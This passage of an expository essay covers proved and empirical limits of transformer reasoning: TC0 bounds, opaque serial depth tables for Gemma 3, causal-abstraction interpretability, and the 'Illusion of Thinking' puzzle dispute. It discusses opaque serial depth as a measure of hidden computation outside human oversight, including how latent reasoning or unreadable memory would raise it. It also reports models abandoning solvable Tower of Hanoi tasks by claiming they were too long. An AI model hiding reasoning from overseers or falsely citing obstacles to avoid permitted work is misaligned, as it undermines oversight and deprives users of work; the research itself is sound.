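5. Repeating the argument shows that n steps would be enough for everything solvable in n^1.3 steps, n^1.4 steps, and eventually n^9.

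The last conclusion is false. Computer scientists proved in the 1960s that a Turing machine can solve more problems if it has enough extra time. Transformers and Turing machines can simulate each other, so a transformer must be able to solve more problems with n^9 written steps than with n. This argument works only for chains at least as long as the input, and it does not provide an example of a useful problem that requires the extra steps.

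None of these theorems requires the written steps to make sense to a human. The model could use an arbitrary symbol for each of the 120 orders of the cups, and the chain would work just as well.

### Counting the information that attention can carry

Another type of proof avoids conjectures by counting how much information can pass from one part of the input to another. Suppose a one-layer transformer is given a prompt about n employees and n offices. The prompt contains a list of every employee's manager and a list of every employee's office, with one token for each entry, and ends by asking which office Ann's manager works in.

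The model has to produce its answer at the last position. Attention gives that position a weighted sum of the entries, in which each entry's weight depends only on the question and that entry. The question mentions Ann but not her manager, so the weights on the office entries can't depend on who her manager is. Together, the office entries contribute one weighted sum and one total weight for each attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel). Anybody could be Ann's manager, so if the model always answers correctly, these numbers must encode the whole list of offices. There are n^n possible lists, so the numbers need at least n log₂ n bits.

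A layer of width 8,192, divided among 64 heads, produces 8,192 + 64 = 8,256 such numbers. At 16 bits each, that is 132,096 bits. A list for 10,000 employees needs about 132,900 bits, so this layer must get some questions wrong whatever its weights are. Two layers avoid the problem, since the last position can find the manager in the first layer and the office in the second. A chain of thought also works, because the model can write down the manager's name.

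Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou published an argument of this kind for single layers in 2024. Chen, Peng and Wu then extended the approach to any fixed number of layers. They proved that a transformer with L layers needs a width that grows as a power of the input length to follow a chain of L such lookups, while a transformer with one more layer can do so with a far smaller width. Their proof applies to transformers in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, as in today's language models.

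Proving such a limit would be much harder for transformers whose positions can also look ahead. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that such a proof would give new lower bounds for constant-depth circuits whose gates' outputs depend only on how many of their inputs are 1. That would be a breakthrough in complexity theory, because the usual methods fail for these circuits.

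### Padding and looping

Meaningless extra tokens do not take a transformer out of TC0. Padding an input of n tokens to a length of n² requires a larger circuit, but its size is still polynomial in n and its depth is the same.

A looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, can avoid the limit if the number of repetitions grows with the input. For 1,024 cup instructions, ten repetitions would be enough if each repetition combined neighbouring instructions in pairs. The TC0 theorem assumes a fixed depth, so it doesn't apply to such a model.

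If the model always repeats its layers four times, the theorem does apply. Four times a constant is still a constant, so the looped model and the original are both in TC0, although the looped model can do four times as many steps in sequence. Comparing particular models therefore requires counting their steps.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed opaque serial depth, the longest serial computation between points that humans can read, to provide such a count. They treat the network as a circuit whose wires carry numbers with a fixed precision. A gate can do one of two things:

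- combine two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger one;
- apply a smooth function, or one made of smooth pieces, to a single number.

Finding the minimum depth over all circuits of polynomial size is usually impractical, so they calculate the depth of one circuit that works:

1. Mark the points that humans can read. In an ordinary language model, these are the input and output tokens.
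2. Follow every path from one readable point until it reaches the next.
3. Count one step for each permitted operation. If an operation combines n numbers, such as a sum, count log₂ n steps, rounded up.
4. Take the path with the highest total.

They demonstrate this on a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. The first hidden layer takes one step to multiply and one to replace negatives with zero, with nothing to add because there is only one input. The second takes one step to multiply, two to add four numbers in pairs, and one to replace negatives with zero. The output takes one step to multiply and two to add. The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps.

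For Google's Gemma 3 models, with the longest text that each can process, the same method gives:

| Model | Layers | Opaque serial depth, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

In the smallest model, 22 layers attend only to the 512 most recent tokens and add 169 steps each. The other four attend to the whole text and add 181 steps each. Converting tokens to numbers at the start and numbers to a prediction at the end takes another 48 steps. The largest model has about 27 times as many weights as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. The length of the text affects depth even less, since doubling it adds 20 steps to the largest model.

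Other designs behave very differently. In the next table, L is the number of layers, D the width (how many numbers the network stores for each token), T the number of tokens and K the number of steps in the chain of thought.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows as |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L(log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D |
| Transformer with a latent chain of thought | K × L(log T + log D) |
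| Model with unreadable memory that lasts between queries | no limit in terms of L, T and D |

A recurrent network passes an internal state from each token to the next, so an unreadable path of computation can run from token to token as well as from layer to layer. With a latent chain of thought, the model feeds its final list of numbers back in as input without turning it into a word. If Gemma 3 27B could do this for 1,000 steps, its limit would rise from 11,662 to more than 11 million.

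This assumes that people cannot understand the numbers the model feeds back. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that there is no precise definition of what humans can read, so someone has to judge what counts as readable. They also point out that a readable intermediate result may not explain the reasoning. A text diffusion model, which repeatedly revises a whole passage, might write "The answer is 8" and then change the 8 to a 7. A reader could see that the model had changed its answer but not why. The measure still treats both versions as readable, so the model's depth is that of a single revision.

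They also wrote a program that calculates the depth automatically. Its results for Gemma 3 are 27 to 29 per cent higher than their own figures because it misses some shortcuts. They used it to compare Gemma 3 12B with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. That model uses a similar number of weights per token (11 billion), but its depth was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma. They conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have less depth. That may be true, but the model they tested also has fewer layers than Gemma (28 compared with 48), and they measured it on a much shorter text (512 tokens compared with 128,000).

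### A different set of gates

In 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed a variant of opaque serial depth that companies could report for their models. It has a stricter rule for which points count as readable by humans. The tokens must come from a vocabulary that the model first learned from human-made text, code or other media, and developers must not later turn them into a code for something else. A company could therefore work out the depth before training begins. However, a chain of thought still counts as readable even if training accidentally makes it unintelligible.

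The variant also allows much more powerful gates. Each gate may compute any function from two 32-bit numbers to one 32-bit number, so it is in effect a lookup table with 2^64 rows. Redwood limits the circuit to 10^26 gates to prevent one enormous table from replacing the whole model. This limit excludes tables of any useful size. For example, with Gemma's vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, storing an arbitrary answer for every nine-token prompt would take about 3 × 10^29 gates.

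This can reduce the depth of the tiny network from 9 to 1. The network has one number as its input and one as its output, so if both have 32 bits, a single gate can replace the whole network.

The effect on a language model is smaller, because each layer mixes thousands of numbers and a gate can still take only two. For a standard transformer, Redwood estimates the depth as

layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ length⌉ + 17),

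where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Sums over the width of the network account for most of this. The 17 includes 7 steps for a sum over the 128 numbers in an attention head, 2 because part of each layer is four times as wide as the rest, and 8 for smaller operations. For a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives

60 × (4 × 13 + 17 + 17) = 60 × 86 = 5,160.

Doubling the number of layers would double this. Doubling the width would add only 240 steps, and doubling the length of the text only 60.

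For Gemma 3 1B, Redwood's detailed calculation gives 1,954 steps, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 4,490. It is the same model doing the same thing, and the difference comes from three ways of shortening the circuit:

- One gate can do several operations. Multiplying two numbers by their weights, adding the results and replacing a negative total with zero takes three steps in the original count and one in Redwood's.
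- Gemma's activations have 16 bits, so a 32-bit wire can carry two of them. A gate can then add four numbers at once instead of two.
- The network rescales its numbers repeatedly, and a circuit can calculate the scaling factors while it is doing something else.

Comparing one company's figure from the first method with another's from the second would therefore be a mistake.

Both figures are upper bounds, since each comes from one particular circuit. Even the true minimum would only be an upper limit on how much serial reasoning a model could do between readable tokens, because the steps need not be reasoning. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, every layer twice runs a procedure that repeatedly rescales a table of 16 numbers. Each run takes about 100 steps, which adds up to about 12,200 steps over 61 layers. The procedure has no learned weights and could hardly contain a hidden plan,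 and Redwood regards the high count as a flaw in its definition.

Redwood also shows that a recurrent design does not always mean great depth. Mamba, a network that normally passes a state from one token to the next, has a mathematically equivalent form that computes the steps in parallel, so its depth is only moderately greater than a transformer's. This fits Merrill and Sabharwal's parallelism tradeoff, the conjecture that any design as easy to run in parallel as a transformer will have similar limits. Training on a huge scale depends on running in parallel, so developers may have to choose between efficient training and long chains of hidden steps.

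So far, larger models have not been much deeper. In the open models that Redwood examined, depth grew roughly as the fourth root of the number of weights used per token. If that continues, and the computing power used for training keeps growing fivefold each year, depth will double only every three to four years. Looping can double depth at once by running all the layers twice.

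## The view that only looking inside can settle it

A ceiling on serial depth limits how much a model can compute in one pass, but it doesn't show how much of that computation the model uses for a particular answer. Some interpretability researchers argue that only the model's internal states can show this, because many different mechanisms give the same outputs on any set of tests people have time to run.

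The philosopher David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, describes an extreme case. One machine outputs 0 whatever number it receives. Another exhaustively calculates whether the number is prime, outputting 0 at every step and again at the end, whatever the result. No test of their outputs could distinguish them. The behaviour requires almost no computation, but the second machine does a great deal.

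It is easy to work out how many operations a language model performs, but harder to find out which intermediate results it computes and whether they affect its answer. Researchers have a great advantage here over people who study brains. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) points out that they can observe everything inside an artificial network and change any part of it, as far as their computing power allows.

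### From probing to intervention

The weakest method is *probing*. Researchers run a network on many inputs, record its activations at some layer and train a small program, called a probe, to predict a variable from them, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain information about that variable. Riechers and colleagues used a linear probe to recover points on a disc from their networks' activations.

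A powerful probe may itself compute the variable it is meant to detect. For example, a probe that can do 63 XORs can compute the parity of 64 bits from the raw input, before the network has computed anything. Researchers therefore often limit probes to weighted sums. But even a simple probe shows only that the information is present, and the network may never use it.

*Causal intervention* tests whether a network uses the information in its internal state. Researchers change part of that state and check whether the output changes as they predicted. In a common version, the *interchange intervention*, they replace some of the network's activations with those from a different input. If they copy activations from a sentence about keys into a sentence about a key, and the next word changes from "is" to "are", then the network uses those activations to choose the verb.

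### Matching a whole algorithm

*Causal abstraction* extends this from one variable to a whole algorithm. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a circuit that takes four bits, checks whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal, and outputs 1 if both checks give the same result. The output is 1 exactly when the number of ones is even, so the circuit computes parity with 0 and 1 swapped.

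They also describe a small neural network with the same behaviour. Two units in its first layer calculate x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁, replacing negative results with 0. Both units are therefore 0 if the first two bits match, and otherwise one is 1. Another pair of units does the same for the last two bits. To translate the network's state into the circuit's, one reads each check as "yes" if its two units are equal and "no" if they differ.

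An interchange intervention can then test the translation:

1. Run the network on 1000 and record the first pair of units, which are 1 and 0.
2. Run it on 0000, but put those two values in place of the first pair.
3. Make the same change in the circuit. Its first check becomes "no" while its second stays "yes", so it outputs 0.
4. See whether the network's output also translates to 0.

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two agree for every change of this kind. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which activations correspond to which variable, so researchers usually train a transformation of a layer's activations, often a rotation, to make a few of the new coordinates behave like the algorithm's variable. They score the match by the percentage of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts.

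### Replacing the spider

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) applies intervention to questions that depend on an unstated fact. One prompt, given to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers 8. It could get this answer either by identifying the spider and then retrieving its number of legs, or by using a learned direct association between webs, legs and 8.

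To find out, the researchers calculated a direction in the model's activations for each token in its vocabulary. Moving the activations in the "spider" direction makes the model more likely to say "spider", immediately or later in the text. They averaged this effect over 1,000 varied prompts, so the directions do not depend on any one question. In the middle layers, "spider" appeared strongly in the activations for the question about webs, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer.

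They then measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activations contained and swapped the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. The model's most likely answer changed from 8 to 6.

They repeated this on 50 prompts, replacing each unspoken concept with a random one of the same type. The model's top answer changed to fit the replacement in 54 per cent of trials with the small model Haiku 4.5, and in 70 per cent each with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

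The swap could have worked only because the "spider" direction already contained some of the "8" direction, so that exchanging it for "ant" brought in some of "6". To test this, the researchers compared it with swapping the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect about 17 per cent earlier in the network, which suggests that the model used its representation of the animal before it had worked out the number.

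They also compared the word directions with an ordinary probe. For each unspoken concept, they took the average activations over prompts that implied it and subtracted the average over all the concepts. They split the result into a part made of at most 25 word directions and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance, but it had most of the effect:

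| What the researchers swapped, in 90 prompts | Answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The single word direction | 60% |
| The part of the probe made of word directions | 61% |
| The rest of the probe | 28% |
| The rest, with the word directions held fixed | 6% |

Most of what the probe detected therefore had little effect on the answer. In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the language of the passage, the replacement changed the answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The word "Spanish" was about equally easy to detect in both tasks, so a probe alone would not have revealed the difference.

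The model must have had some information about the language to continue in it, so it presumably used a different representation. An intervention with no effect therefore rules out only one place where the network might store the information it uses.

### A rock that runs any program

To compare a network with an algorithm, researchers need a map between their states. Critics of the idea that minds are computers have long argued that, with a rich enough map, any object implements any computation. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave a detailed version of this argument in 1988.

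A machine that alternates between two states, A and B, once a minute might go through the sequence ABABABA between 12:00 and 12:07. We can describe a rock as doing the same. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because its surroundings are always affecting it slightly. We can therefore label every state it passes through in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes A, and all the others B. The same method works for any machine without inputs. If such a labelling were enough to implement a computation, asking which computation a system performs would be pointless.

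Chalmers replies that the labels describe only what happened during those seven minutes. A system that implements the machine must also make the right transitions in circumstances that did not arise. If someone had warmed the rock at 12:03, it might have entered states that have no label. If the machine has states that it did not enter during this run, nothing in the rock corresponds to them.

In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, a reply to Chalmers, Bishop (2002) defends the weaker claim that, over a limited time, any open system implements the *trace* of a machine's run, meaning the states the machine actually went through. A trace isn't enough for measuring computation, because saying that a system uses a variable means that its output could have been different if the variable had been different.

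Chalmers also shows that getting all the transitions right is not enough. Suppose the machine that always outputs 0 keeps a list of every input it receives, and has a dial with spare settings. Each sequence of inputs produces a different list, so we can label each list with the state the prime-tester would be in after the same inputs. We can label the dial's settings with any states left over. Every output and every transition is then correct, including transitions that never happen. By this standard the machine tests for primes, although it does no arithmetic.

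His solution is to require the parts to match as well. A prime-testing program keeps different values in different places, so each value must correspond to a separate region of the physical system that can vary independently. The machine with the list fails this test because all its values come from the same list. A system could get around the requirement if every part recorded the previous state of all the parts. But a system with three parts would then triple in size at every step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times as large. Chalmers concludes that no physically possible system could get around the requirement this way. He still regards his definition as imperfect, because it doesn't exclude impossibly large systems that do.

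### A waterfall that plays chess

Scott Aaronson responds to a similar argument in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011). A waterfall turns each possible initial state of the water into a different final state, so someone who is free to label these states in any way can make the waterfall's changes correspond to the steps of a chess program. Aaronson considers how much computation this labelling requires. To use the waterfall to choose a move, someone would have to convert the chess position into an initial state of the water, and the final state into a move. He conjectures that any program that played chess with the waterfall's help could be replaced by one that plays equally well without it, using similar amounts of time and memory. In that case, the conversion would be doing all the computation needed to choose the move.

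Complexity theorists face the same difficulty when they define the hardest problems in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. A problem is among the hardest if a solver for it can be used to solve every other problem in P. But if the program that uses the solver may itself run for polynomial time, it can solve the other problem without the solver, so every problem in P would count as one of the hardest. Theorists avoid this by limiting the program, for example to a logarithmic amount of memory.

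Aaronson suggests the same rule for philosophers. A claim that two computations are equivalent has content only if the conversion between them is too weak to solve the problem on its own. The rule also deals with the machine that always outputs 0, because reading the prime-tester's state off its list of inputs would require doing the prime-tester's calculations.

### Any network and any algorithm

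The same objection applies to causal abstraction, as another of Geiger and colleagues' circuits illustrates. This circuit computes the parity answer from all four bits in one step and copies it to the output. It also checks whether the first two bits are equal, but never uses the result.

We can now define a new variable that is 1 if this unused check equals the final answer and 0 if it doesn't. This variable always shows whether the last two bits are equal. Described in terms of the unused check and the new variable, the circuit looks exactly like the original one, which combines two checks to get its answer. Changing the unused check while holding the new variable fixed even changes the final answer, but only because holding the new variable fixed requires the final answer to change too.

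Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a suitable map can make almost any network look as if it implements any algorithm with the same outputs. They make five assumptions:

- one can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as one can with texts;
- in every layer, different inputs produce different activations;
- in every layer, some activations lead to each possible output;
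- the network has room for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer;
- the network gives the right output for every input.

The theorem states that each layer then has a reversible map under which every interchange intervention has exactly the effect that the algorithm predicts.

The proof resembles Chalmers's trick with the list of inputs. Since a layer's activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can calculate the algorithm's variables from them and give each variable its own coordinate. After a swap, running the map in reverse gives activations that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. The network doesn't have to perform any of the algorithm's intermediate steps, because the map can perform them.

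Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They first used a version of the four-bit problem in which each bit is replaced by a list of four numbers. In a small, untrained network with random weights, their most complex map matched the algorithm on over 80 per cent of swaps. Guessing would be right about half the time, because the answer is yes or no.

They then tested a task in which a sentence says, for example, that Juana and Kristi found a mango and Kristi gave it to someone, and the model must continue with "Juana". The algorithm works out which of the two people is giving and names the other. With non-linear maps, the researchers matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained language models of every size they tried, from 31 million to 410 million weights. They could also match it, though less well, to trained models with 31 and 70 million weights, which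 had never learned the task. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map matched the algorithm to that model almost perfectly throughout training and even before it began.

### Limiting the map

The most common defence is to allow only linear maps, which form weighted sums of the activations and so can do little computing of their own. In the largest of these models, linear maps came close to a perfect match only when training was complete, and their success roughly followed the model's own, as it should in a useful test. But there is evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, so a linear map could miss a real mechanism. This is the dilemma in the paper's title, because more complicated maps can find mechanisms that don't exist.

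Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that even linear maps can mislead. They imagine a language model in which one direction in the activations controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. They then add a unit that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no effect.

Suppose this unit reads −3 for "man" and 3 for "woman", and the reading for number is −1 when the subject is singular. A linear map can use the diagonal between the two directions as its variable. Replacing the diagonal value from a sentence about a man with the value from a sentence about a woman then raises both readings by 3. The reading for number goes from −1 to 2, and "The man next to the counter is" becomes "The man next to the counter are". The model's choice of verb appears to depend on the subject's gender, although the model never uses gender for this. The researchers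 also found such false matches in trained models, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a good match under intervention is necessary but not sufficient.

Another response is to count the map's complexity against it. Researchers who use probes argued for years about how to weigh accuracy against complexity, without agreeing on a method. Aaronson's rule suggests that, at a minimum, the map should not be able to do the task by itself. One practical check is to train the same kind of map on an untrained network. If the map succeeds there too, a good score on the trained network is not evidence that training produced the algorithm.

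A third option is to test the map on unfamiliar inputs. Sutter and colleagues found that their maps scored low on sentences with names missing from the maps' training data. Geiger and colleagues also think that generalisation and prediction are the best guide to which maps to allow. But this test doesn't catch every false match, because the maps for untrained models worked on new sentences with familiar names. These restrictions also don't guarantee a single answer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a network and an algorithm can match under more than one map.

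The spider experiment meets these standards fairly well. Its word directions are linear, and the researchers calculated them from general text instead of training them to make the swaps succeed. The same directions also worked for several questions, as replacing "France" with "China" in the activations changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. However, in 192 such trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 swaps produced the predicted answer. Doubling the strength of the change raised this to 101. The swaps worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The evidence that the model uses the unspoken concept is therefore strong for some questions and weak for others.

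### What the system uses and what the behaviour requires

Findings like these show at most that a particular system uses a particular mechanism on the inputs tested, not that the behaviour requires it. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to use the concept of a spider to get from webs to eight legs, but another model could have learned the answer as a single fact.

The gap is clearer in arithmetic. Gurnee and colleagues asked Opus 4.5 for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and it answered 49 without writing out any working. At the last position in the prompt, 21 became the most prominent word in the activations about 71 per cent of the way through the network. It was replaced by 42 about 8 per cent of the network's depth later, and then by 49 in the final layers. Interventions confirmed that the values affected the result at these depths. The model therefore appears to have done the three steps in sequence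 within one forward pass.

But a system can answer such questions without doing three steps in sequence. There are 100^4, or 100 million, expressions of this form with whole numbers from 0 to 99. A table of all the answers would fit in less than 200 megabytes, and the system would need only one retrieval per question. Similarly, evidence that a network plans its rhymes or looks ahead in chess would not show that every good poet or chess player must do so.

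A theorem about all agents of some kind, such as the one by Richens and colleagues, can establish that a behaviour requires certain resources. Studying individual networks cannot establish this, but it can lower the upper bound on what the behaviour requires. For example, if a small part of a network can produce the behaviour without the rest, the behaviour requires no more resources than that part uses.

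## Whether the proved limits apply to actual trained models

Most theorems about transformers do not by themselves prove that a particular trained model cannot do some task, though people often cite them as proof. They concern inputs that grow without limit, and a transformer fails by their definition if it gives even one wrong answer. A commercial model has a fixed size and can read only a limited amount of text. It mostly receives inputs like those it was trained on, and it can be useful without always being right.

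Most theorists believe that one forward pass of a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot track the five cups through arbitrarily long lists of instructions. But Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and can read only about 131,000 tokens. If each instruction took one token, combining neighbouring instructions in pairs until one remained would take 17 rounds, which leaves more than three layers for each round. So the theorem is no reason to think that this model is too shallow for the longest list it can read. The model may still fail, because it may not have learned this method in training.

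A proof that a model must fail somewhere also doesn't show how often it fails. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli prove in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that, for any language model, there is some task a computer could do on which the model gives wrong answers. They acknowledge that this reveals little about how likely wrong answers are. A later paper makes the same distinction in its title, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025).

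Memorisation can widen the gap between the worst case and the typical one. *Transformer-Based Large Language Models Are Not General Learners*, by Chen, Liang and Lin, proves that a transformer of polynomial size cannot carry out every basic operation, even on quite short inputs. But it also proves that such a transformer can memorise a polynomial number of individual cases, and suggests that this partly explains why language models do so well in practice.

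### Trained weights as non-uniform circuits

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow raises a different difficulty in *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits*. Non-uniform circuits, which can differ for each input length, can solve some problems that no program can. For example, suppose all computer programs are numbered, and the correct output for every input of length n is 1 if program n eventually stops and 0 if it doesn't. A tiny circuit can handle any one length, because it only has to output the same bit for every input of that length. But no program can compute the right bit for every length.

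Fortnow used to regard non-uniformity as a technicality that rarely helped in practice. He changed his mind because training neural networks produces circuits that nobody could have written down directly. When companies build larger networks, they train them again and get new weights.

This weakens claims about what transformers can never do. For example, the proof that a single forward pass cannot always tell whether some sequence of actions reaches a goal assumes that a program with very little memory can write out the model's circuit for every input length. Such a program exists for one fixed set of weights, so that model must fail on some inputs once they are long enough. But if a company trains a new network each time it needs to handle longer inputs, the proof doesn't cover the series of networks as a whole.

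Theorists can prove little about the limits of non-uniform circuits. Fortnow points out that nobody has ruled out that non-uniform TC0 circuits can solve every problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. NEXP includes every problem in P and NP, and every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. He would find it incredibly surprising if these circuits could solve even every problem in P, but nobody has proved that they can't.

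He also takes recent progress in AI as evidence that non-uniform circuits are far more powerful than anyone expected. Many of the most impressive models write long chains of thought, and so do much more than one pass through a shallow circuit, which weakens this evidence. When a reader asked why he assumed constant depth, he replied that such theorems are hard to match to real systems, and that "shallow" still means hundreds of layers.

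### Shortcuts that training finds

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) studied what shallow transformers learn when a task seems to need many steps. The tasks were to follow automata, devices with a fixed number of memory states, such as the one that checked the lift's moves. Following an automaton through 100 symbols one at a time takes 100 steps. A *shortcut* is a network that gives the same answers but whose depth grows more slowly than the input's length.

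The paper proves that a shortcut of logarithmic depth always exists. Constant depth is enough for many automata, but probably not for those whose rearrangements are as complicated as shuffling the five cups.

A transformer needs only one layer to compute parity, which is whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s. The step-by-step automaton stores a single bit and flips it whenever it reads a 1. A transformer can instead use attention to add up all the bits at once, which for 10110 gives 3. The small network in the same layer then converts the count to "odd" or "even", but it has to learn separately for each count whether that count is odd.

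Liu and colleagues trained transformers with up to 16 layers on random sequences of 100 symbols for 19 different automata. For every automaton, including the one for rearrangements of five objects, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99 per cent right on new sequences of the same kind. The training data contained only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so the networks could not have memorised the answers.

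The shortcut for parity generalised poorly, however. Only about one in a thousand random 100-bit strings contains more than 65 ones, so high counts were rare in training. Accuracy fell when the researchers changed the proportion of ones, and fell sharply on strings longer than those in training. A recurrent network, which updates its state after every symbol, remained perfectly accurate, as did a transformer trained to write down each state and attend most to recent states.

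What the networks had seen in training was a better guide to both results than the TC0 limit, which predicts neither. The transformers failed at parity on unfamiliar strings even though parity is inside TC0. They also handled 100 instructions almost perfectly on the five-cups problem, which is probably outside TC0.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, started a much more public dispute about limits. It tested models that write a long chain of thought on puzzles of increasing size. The best known was the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may use a third peg but never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the puzzle takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

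The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero at around eight or nine disks. They also began to write shorter chains of thought near that point, although they had plenty of tokens left. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had hit a fundamental limit on reasoning.

No theorem predicts a limit there, because a simple rule gives the next move from the current position, and a model that writes out its moves runs a new forward pass for every token.

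Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the design of the experiments. (Lawsen credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing.) There were three main objections:

- A complete answer can be too long. At ten tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for only about 12 disks.
- Some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river without any actor meeting a rival agent unprotected. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, this is impossible.
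- When asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

The objection about River Crossing was correct, and in their revised paper Shojaee and colleagues use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They add that the models were already mostly failing on puzzles with three pairs, which take only 11 moves to solve.

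Answer length poorly explains the Hanoi results, because accuracy collapsed well before the answers became too long for the output limit. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves required. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came early and suggests that models stop because they misjudge how much they can write. Asking models to write a program that solves the puzzle doesn't settle the matter either. It shows that they know the algorithm, which is in many programming textbooks, but a computer would make all 32,767 moves for them.

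Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both experiments with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, so no answer had to be long, but the model still struggled from about eight disks. On solvable versions of River Crossing, it succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The number of moves alone therefore does not measure a puzzle's difficulty.

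### Small errors and early stopping

Even a small, constant error rate per move makes the chance of a perfect solution collapse suddenly as disks are added, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. The table shows this chance, assuming every move is equally likely to be right.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
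| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 2% | 66% |

If a model makes errors one-tenth as often, the collapse comes at three or four more disks. A model can therefore fail abruptly without reaching a limit on what it can compute.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested this idea by asking models for the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle. The researchers numbered the disks at random so that a memorised solution would not work. As the number of moves grew, accuracy fell along the curve that accumulating random errors would produce, and the researchers concluded that reasoning itself had not failed.

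Shojaee and colleagues report two results that count against this simple explanation. When they made the model DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most probable token, its accuracy still collapsed at eight disks. This rules out unlucky choices among tokens, though the most probable token can still be wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake after move 100 with ten disks, but before move 50 with 12. A constant error rate doesn't explain that difference, so larger puzzles may also make each move less reliable.

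In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles and again found sudden drops in accuracy. They argue that genuine algorithmic reasoning would get worse gradually, so the drops suggest pattern matching. But a system that followed the right algorithm with occasional errors would also show a sudden drop, as their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi implies.

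In many failures, the model does not attempt the task. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) gave six models Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks, all of which fitted within the models' token limits. They used a panel of language models to distinguish failures where a model stopped and wrote that the task was too long from failures where it tried and got the answer wrong.

| Model | Failures by stopping early |
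|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4 Mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

The two models at the top are also the main ones in Apple's study, so early stopping probably caused part of the collapse that study reported. Some of these models might have failed even if they had continued. But training a model on solutions that did not stop early cut early stopping by more than half, which would be strange if a fixed limit caused it. Most failures by the models at the bottom were real attempts that went wrong.

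Another criticism is that Apple tested models under unusual restrictions. *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) describes the collapse as an "agentic gap" rather than a failure of reasoning. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) found that leading models solved about 1 per cent of problems with many dependent steps when they had no tools, and 88 per cent when they could write and run code.

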